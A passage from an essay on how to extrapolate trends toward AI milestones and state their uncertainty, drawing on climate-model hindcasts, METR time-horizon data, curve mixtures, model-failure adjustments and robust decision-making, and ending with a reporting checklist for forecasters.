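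James Hansen's 1988 projection of global warming is the best-known example. Its middle scenario, which Hansen's team considered the most plausible, overestimated warming up to 2017 by about 54%. Forcing in that scenario grew 27% faster than in reality, mainly because the team expected too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. The projected warming per unit of forcing was also roughly 20% too high, which is within the uncertainty. The world has since warmed further, and RealClimate reported in January 2026 that observed temperatures were only a little below that scenario.

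The correction can also show that a projection was right by luck. Gavin Schmidt explains in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that a 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell got the temperature rise about right because two errors cancelled. Mitchell's model was too sensitive, and the forcing he assumed was too low.

The improvement from 10 to 14 may slightly overstate the models' accuracy, because past forcing is uncertain, which makes it easier for a projection to count as consistent. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 both before and after the correction.

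Success on global temperature also doesn't extend to everything a climate model calculates. Hargreaves and Annan (2014), in *Can we trust climate models?*, trust the models on broad patterns, such as land warming more than oceans, but found little evidence that the models could predict local changes or how the climate would change over the next decade. More detailed models aren't always better, even on global temperature. According to Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, the latest generation on average simulates warming about 25% faster than observed since 1970. The IPCC therefore made its own adjusted projections, and Carbon Brief's *State of the climate* found that temperatures in 2025 almost exactly matched the central projection. The adjustment is still disputed, because Aris (2026), in *The world is on track to warm 25% more*, reports on a new test that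 favours the hotter models.

AI forecasters could separate the effect of compute from the amount of compute in the same way. If a forecaster predicts a five-day time horizon for 2028 and the actual figure is two days, the model may have overstated the effect of compute, or companies may have bought less compute than the forecaster assumed. Publishing the assumed compute with the forecast makes it possible to find out which happened.

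### How far the comparison extends to AI

AI has enough in common with these technologies for their record to be relevant. It depends on chips, and Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies include transistors, whose cost fell by about 40% a year. AI developers also replace methods that stop working, as chipmakers did. The hindcasts therefore support presuming that a measured AI trend will continue for a few years, within a widening range, unless there is a specific reason to predict a sudden stop or jump.

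The presumption that a trend will continue weakens quickly the further ahead one forecasts, because the AI record is short. METR's time-horizon data go back to 2019, and a forecaster who extends only the faster growth since 2024 has less than three years of data. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, uncertainty about the trend itself would be the main source of error in any forecast further ahead than that.

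AI forecasters also lack a stable unit. A dollar per watt, corrected for inflation, means the same in 2013 and 2023, but METR's time horizons can shift when it changes its tasks, as it did twice in 2026. Farmer and Lafond had a milder version of this problem with television sets, whose quality improved as well as their price. Their error formula covers shocks to cost but doesn't account for changes in what is being measured.

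The effect of feedback is harder to assess. AI increasingly does AI research, a kind of feedback that technologies such as solar panels lack. Computers are an intermediate case, since engineers have long used them to design chips. Farmer and Lafond cite studies that found computing improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and suggest that Moore's law may be a good approximation only over 50 years or less. But people made most of the important decisions in chip design, so this history can't show what happens when AI does nearly all the research.

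The largest difference is that the solar forecasts had a defined target. Farmer and Lafond could calculate when solar panels were likely to become cheaper than a competitor, because both had a price. If the competitor starts at a third of the price and doesn't improve, solar has an even chance of being cheaper after about 11 years. Transformative AI has no such threshold, so even a perfect extrapolation of time horizons or index scores would not show when it will arrive.

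## How to state the uncertainty of an extrapolation

Farmer and Lafond could give a tested error range for their solar forecast because they had data on dozens of other technologies to check their method against. AI forecasters have only a few short records, many of which cover the same models, so some of their stated uncertainty has to come from judgement. Readers can assess that judgement only if the forecaster states it separately from what the data show.

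### What a confidence band leaves out

Noise is the scatter of individual results around a trend, as when one model does unusually well on METR's tasks. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers in a formula, such as whether time horizons double every 100 days or every 120. Structural uncertainty is doubt about the formula itself, such as whether horizons grow exponentially at all.

Statistical software can draw two bands around a fitted line. The narrower band shows where the line itself might lie, given uncertainty in its parameters. The wider band also accounts for noise and shows where the next result might fall. Both are calculated as if the line's shape were correct, so they can be narrow even when the forecast is badly wrong.

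Kwa and colleagues' original estimate of the doubling time had a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Extrapolating at those rates from o3's horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025 gives 10 to 20 hours by November 2026, but the best models had reached about 40 hours by then. Error in measuring a single model could explain some of the difference. But the doubling time had fallen to about 110 days, far outside the interval. The interval only covered uncertainty about a constant growth rate, not the possibility that the rate would change.

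Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which uncertainty bands calculated from how well a line fits its own data were too narrow. Errors from hindcasts are a better basis for these bands because they include the effects of past breaks in the trend. METR's record is too short to supply many hindcasts. Hindcasts from a single technology also overlap, as Lafond and colleagues point out, so a hundred of them contain much less information than a hundred separate tests.

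### Bands that widen with the horizon

Suppose a forecaster in late November 2026 wants to know when AI will reach a 50% time horizon of 2,000 hours, a full-time working year, on software tasks with checkable answers. Reaching 2,000 hours from 40 takes 5.6 more doublings.

Greenblatt gives a doubling time of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, and Faisal gives about 110 days for the latest trend. If we treat these as three yearly changes, they are 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3 doublings a year, with a mean of 2.7 and a standard deviation, K, of 0.67.

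Farmer and Lafond's full formula for the expected squared error τ years ahead, from a record of m yearly changes, is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The middle factor accounts for K being an estimate. With three yearly changes, its denominator is zero, so the expected squared error is infinite. The forecaster can still calculate a 90% range because the errors follow Student's t distribution, a bell curve whose tails are heavier for smaller samples.

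| Years ahead | Central forecast (hours) | 90% range from future shocks alone | 90% range allowing for the short record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 120 to 550 | 53 to 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 540 to 4,800 | 130 to 19,000 |
| 4 | 65,000 | 14,000 to 300,000 | 1,000 to 4.2 million |

After four years, the full range runs from half a working year to about two thousand working years. Three observations are too few to justify a narrower range, but one this wide isn't much use for planning.

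The formula also treats the yearly changes as random variation around a constant average, although each one is larger than the last. Someone who thinks growth is accelerating would see a clear pattern in the same three numbers, with hardly any noise. So how much of the variation counts as noise depends on the kind of trend the forecaster assumes.

### Mixing several curves

A mixture makes that assumption visible. The forecaster gives each of several curves a weight and takes the weighted average of their probabilities. The example below uses three curves. In the first, the doubling time returns to METR's old figure of seven months. In the second, it stays at 3.6 months. In the third, it starts at 3.6 months and shrinks by 10% with each doubling.

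Each curve has its own growth rate, so the term for estimating the rate drops out and only the future shocks remain. K is 0.67 for all three curves, and the table gives the chance that the horizon has reached 2,000 hours by each date. The weights are illustrative.

| Curve | Weight | By May 2028 | By November 2028 | By November 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 15% | Under 1% | 1% | 33% |
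| Doubling every 3.6 months | 60% | 22% | 86% | Over 99% |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 25% | 87% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Mixture | | 35% | 77% | 90% |

The mixture raises the chance of arrival by May 2028 from the steady curve's 22% to 35%, and leaves a 10% chance that the milestone comes after November 2029. Structural uncertainty, which people often treat as a reason to expect later dates, also makes early dates more likely here. An even faster curve is possible. Cotra notes that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

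The chances depend heavily on the weights. If the forecaster gives 50% to the slow curve, 40% to the steady one and 10% to the accelerating one, the chance by May 2028 falls to 17%, and the chance by November 2029 to 67%. With weights of 10%, 40% and 50%, the chances are 52% and 93%.

Past data can't determine the weights, because all three curves are compatible with it. In its 2025 model, the AI Futures Project put 45% on superexponential growth, and it later wrote in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that it should have put more. Automatic methods have the same problem. Lee and colleagues point out that a flat stretch of a scaling curve can mean that performance has levelled off or that a sharp improvement is about to begin. Which of these their network predicts depends on the artificial curves they trained it on, and choosing those curves takes judgement.

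A mixture can also mislead if it contains several versions of the same idea. With equal weights, three slightly different exponential curves and one logistic curve give exponential growth a 75% chance, only because the mixture counts it three times. And a mixture gives no probability to a curve that nobody thought of.

ErnestScribbler found that the starting level could be off by a factor of 2.3, which also affects the forecast. If the true horizon is 17 hours instead of 40, the steady curve's chance of reaching 2,000 hours by May 2028 drops from 22% to about 1%. If it is 92 hours, the chance rises to 75%. A forecast of what AI can actually do has to account for this error, unless it only predicts METR's published figure and METR keeps making the same error.

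### Allowing for the model being wrong

No list of curves is complete, so the forecaster needs a term for everything the model leaves out. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed one for catastrophic risks:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A report can only supply P(X | A), the probability of an event X given that the argument behind the estimate is sound (A). Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The overall probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

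In the AI example, the mixture gives a 90% chance of a working-year horizon by November 2029. If the forecaster thinks the model has a 60% chance of being sound, and would put the chance at 30% otherwise, the result is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66%

The next table shows how much this depends on the two added numbers.

| Chance that the model is sound | 10% chance of the event if it isn't | 30% chance | 50% chance |
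|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42% | 54% | 66% |
| 60% | 58% | 66% | 74% |
| 80% | 74% | 78% | 82% |

Every figure in the table is below 90% because the model gave a probability near certainty and doubt about the model lowered it. For an unlikely event, doubt raises the probability. The mixture gives only about a 0.1% chance of reaching 2,000 hours by November 2027. If the chance is 5% when the model is unsound, the overall figure is about 2%, almost twenty times as high. Forecasters who use doubt about models only to push dates back miss that it can also make early dates more likely.

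Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that an argument is sound by dividing the argument into its theory, model and calculations. In the 1800s, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because nobody then knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet from within. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model. They expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Calculation errors are very common. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found mistakes in about 88% of spreadsheets in real use.

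In the time-horizon forecast, the theory is that success on longer tasks shows the ability the forecaster cares about. The model is the three curves and their weights, and the calculations include any code. If the theory, model and calculations have chances of 80%, 80% and 94% of being right, these multiply to about 60%. Someone who cares about ordinary research work should probably give the theory less than 80%, since Naam found benchmark-based horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one.

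A second argument can help if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 40% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is only 16%. Physicists used this approach for the Large Hadron Collider. They gave three reasons why any black holes it made would be harmless, each meant to hold if the previous one failed. AI forecasters gain less from this approach because their models share so many assumptions.

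The method's weak point is P(X | not A), the chance of the event if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues accept that people are very unlikely to estimate it accurately, but they think even crude estimates are useful. For the risks they studied, a crude estimate could be enough to show that a tiny probability was meaningless. AI forecasts usually start from a moderate probability and a large chance that the argument fails, so a guess at P(X | not A) can change the result by tens of percentage points.

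### Downgrading by experts

Climate scientists use a simpler correction. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* for its fifth assessment took the range that held the middle 90% of climate model results and called it only "likely", which on the IPCC's scale means a chance of at least 66%. For the highest of four emissions scenarios, that range was 2.6 to 4.8°C of warming by the end of the century. The correction raised the estimated chance of an outcome outside the range from 10% to as much as a third.

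If errors follow a bell curve, a range that holds two-thirds of outcomes must be about 1.7 times as wide to hold 90%. That would widen 2.6 to 4.8°C to roughly 1.8 to 5.6°C. Thompson and Smith observe that thousands of hours had gone into refining the models' range, but that this removed much less uncertainty than the models left out. They approve of the downgrade, which came from scientists who had worked on the models.

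An AI forecaster could likewise report a compute model's 90% range as having a two-thirds chance of being right. This is short and easy to understand. But lowering the probability from 90% to two-thirds doesn't show whether the probability removed belongs before the range or after it. Climate scientists also had decades of comparisons between models and observations. No such record exists for AI milestones, so two-thirds could be much too high.

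### Ranges of probabilities, and scenarios with none

A forecaster who can't defend a single probability can give a range, an approach known as imprecise probability. In the last table, someone unwilling to choose a row and column would report a chance of 42% to 82%. A range avoids false precision, but its ends are also guesses, and it may be too wide to guide a decision.

A probability given as a range needs an explanation. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. A range like that could mean that each forecaster is unsure of the probability, or that several forecasters hold precise but different views. In the second case, readers learn more from the separate figures.

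Sometimes it is better to give no probability for part of the range. The IPCC concluded that it had too little evidence to judge how likely any particular sea level above its likely range was. But it did name the one process that could push the sea substantially above that range this century, a collapse of the parts of the Antarctic ice sheet that rest on the sea bed, and judged with medium confidence that this would add no more than several tenths of a metre.

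That is a good pattern for AI scenarios. A forecaster might describe a world in which a new training method removes the need for long human-timed tasks, say what would have to happen first, and estimate how much sooner the milestone would come, without giving the scenario a probability. The drawback is that readers supply their own probabilities. A vivid scenario can seem more likely than a dull one, and planners who must divide a budget between two scenarios implicitly weight them, whatever the forecaster intended.

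### Whether to publish a number at all

The critic titotal thinks that turning beliefs about AI into precise yearly forecasts will "only cement overconfidence" and leave people unprepared when events turn out stranger than they imagined. On this view, a model's headline date usually reaches more people than the doubts about it, so forecasts meant to inform people make their plans worse. titotal advises choosing plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty and avoiding those that would go badly if one's expectations were wrong.

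Formal models can do this kind of harm. In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper linking high public debt to low growth, and politicians used it to defend austerity. Three years later, other economists found that a spreadsheet error had dropped five countries from a key average. They found it because Reinhart and Rogoff had shared the spreadsheet, so the case also supports publishing the calculations behind a number.

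Lifland replies that people who refuse to give a probability still act on an implicit one. Even someone who avoids all costly commitments because the future is uncertain is acting as if AI could be near. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar argument from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers warned against the launch without large statistical trials to rely on. Probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and disputed, but people have to use them when doing nothing is also a choice.

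Lifland also argues that "extreme uncertainty" is too vague to guide a plan. If it meant an equal chance for each of the next thousand years, the chance within three years would be 0.3%, and hardly anyone would prepare. If it meant giving some weight to what executives and researchers at AI companies expect, the chance would be far higher. I think this is the stronger argument, because a robust plan has to work across some range of dates, and choosing that range already requires a rough forecast.

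The two sides disagree less about practice than about principle. Lifland's team also recommends robust plans, as long as they cover early arrival, and titotal objects mainly to exact figures being treated as reliable. Publishing a probability with its range, weights and an allowance for model failure addresses much of that objection.

### Using a forecast in a robust plan

Robust decision-making starts from the options instead of the forecast. The planner works through four steps:

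1. List the options and the futures that matter, including some that the model considers unlikely.
2. Estimate how badly each option would turn out in each future.
3. Look for an option that does tolerably well in all of them, and work out when it would fail.
4. Use the forecast to judge whether that failure is likely enough to justify a different choice.

Suppose a government has to decide how to prepare for AI that can do a software project that would take a person a working year. The costs below are invented and include the preparation and any resulting damage.

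| Option | Cost if the milestone arrives by November 2029 | Cost if it arrives later |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for clearer evidence | 100 | 0 |
| Prepare in stages, and expand if warning signs appear | 30 | 10 |
| Launch an emergency programme now | 25 | 50 |

Staged preparation is never the best choice in hindsight, but it is at most 10 worse than the best, while waiting could be 75 worse and the emergency programme 50 worse. If p is the chance of an early arrival, staged preparation has an expected loss of 30p + 10(1 − p), the lowest of the three when p is between 12.5% and 89%.

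The mixture's 90% is just above that interval, so a government that took the model at face value would narrowly prefer the emergency programme. The adjusted figure of 66% is well inside the interval, as is the whole range from 42% to 82%, so the government doesn't need to settle which figure in the range is right to make this decision.

This result depends on the costs, which are also judgements. If staged preparation were less effective, so that an early arrival cost 60 instead of 30, the emergency programme would be better for any chance above 53%. The range would then span this threshold, and better evidence would be worth paying for. Some decisions, such as whether to release a model's weights, also have no middle option, and a release can't be undone.

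Planners can also learn that they should ignore a forecast. Thompson and Smith worked with the START Network, a group of humanitarian organisations that has 72 hours after an alert to decide whether to release money. Forecasts of heatwaves in Pakistan were reliable several days ahead, early enough to help. For some other hazards and regions, Thompson and Smith expected the forecasts to contain almost no useful information. In those cases the organisations should decide on social, economic and practical grounds, which saves the time they would otherwise spend arguing about the forecast.

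### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Some forecasts affect the outcome they predict. A prediction that a bank will fail can start the run that ruins it, while a warning about an epidemic can prompt measures that stop it. Similarly, a prediction that transformative AI will arrive early may attract investment that speeds development up, or persuade companies and governments to slow it down.

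In 2026, several people used forecasts to argue for slowing AI development. Nguyen and Fithian say METR's chart helped inspire some of those calls. In a November post, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast dates earlier and urged companies to pause or "pace" development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If they succeed, the milestones will not arrive by the dates they forecast.

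A forecast can trigger a company's rules. Cotra describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for dramatically accelerated progress. The company meets it if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic only has to expect such progress, not observe it. On 10 November 2026, the company announced in its amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

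Lifland and colleagues forecast what will happen "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Climate scientists similarly give a separate range of warming for each emissions scenario. In the IPCC's fifth assessment, the ranges for the lowest and highest scenarios, 0.3 to 1.7°C and 2.6 to 4.8°C, don't overlap, so one combined range would have hidden how much the warming depended on policy.

A forecast that is conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown is fairer to the forecaster, because it doesn't count as a mistake if it prompts people to slow down. But some company will probably delay something before any given date, so unless the forecaster has defined "substantial", almost any delay could excuse a miss. A usable definition might be a delay of at least six months to the leading company's largest training run, for safety or regulatory reasons. The condition is also one-sided,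 since it excludes deliberate slowdowns but not deliberate efforts to speed up.

Planners usually need the unconditional probability as well. If the chance of a working-year horizon by November 2029 is 66% without a slowdown and 25% with one, and a slowdown has a 30% chance, the overall figure is

0.7 × 0.66 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 54%

A government deciding whether to impose a slowdown should compare the 66% with the 25%, while a school planning its computing courses needs the 54%.

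### A reporting checklist

Anyone who publishes an extrapolation to an AI milestone should state:

1. the event, the deadline, and the measurement that will settle whether it happened;
2. the data behind the forecast, and how far beyond them it goes;
3. the range due to noise and parameter uncertainty, with the number of observations that support it;
4. the curves considered, their weights, and the result under at least one other set of weights;
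5. the chance that the whole model is wrong, the probability of the event in that case, and the forecast before and after this adjustment;
6. any condition, such as no deliberate slowdown, with a precise definition and the chance that it will hold;
7. the results over the next year that would make the forecaster change the date or abandon the model.
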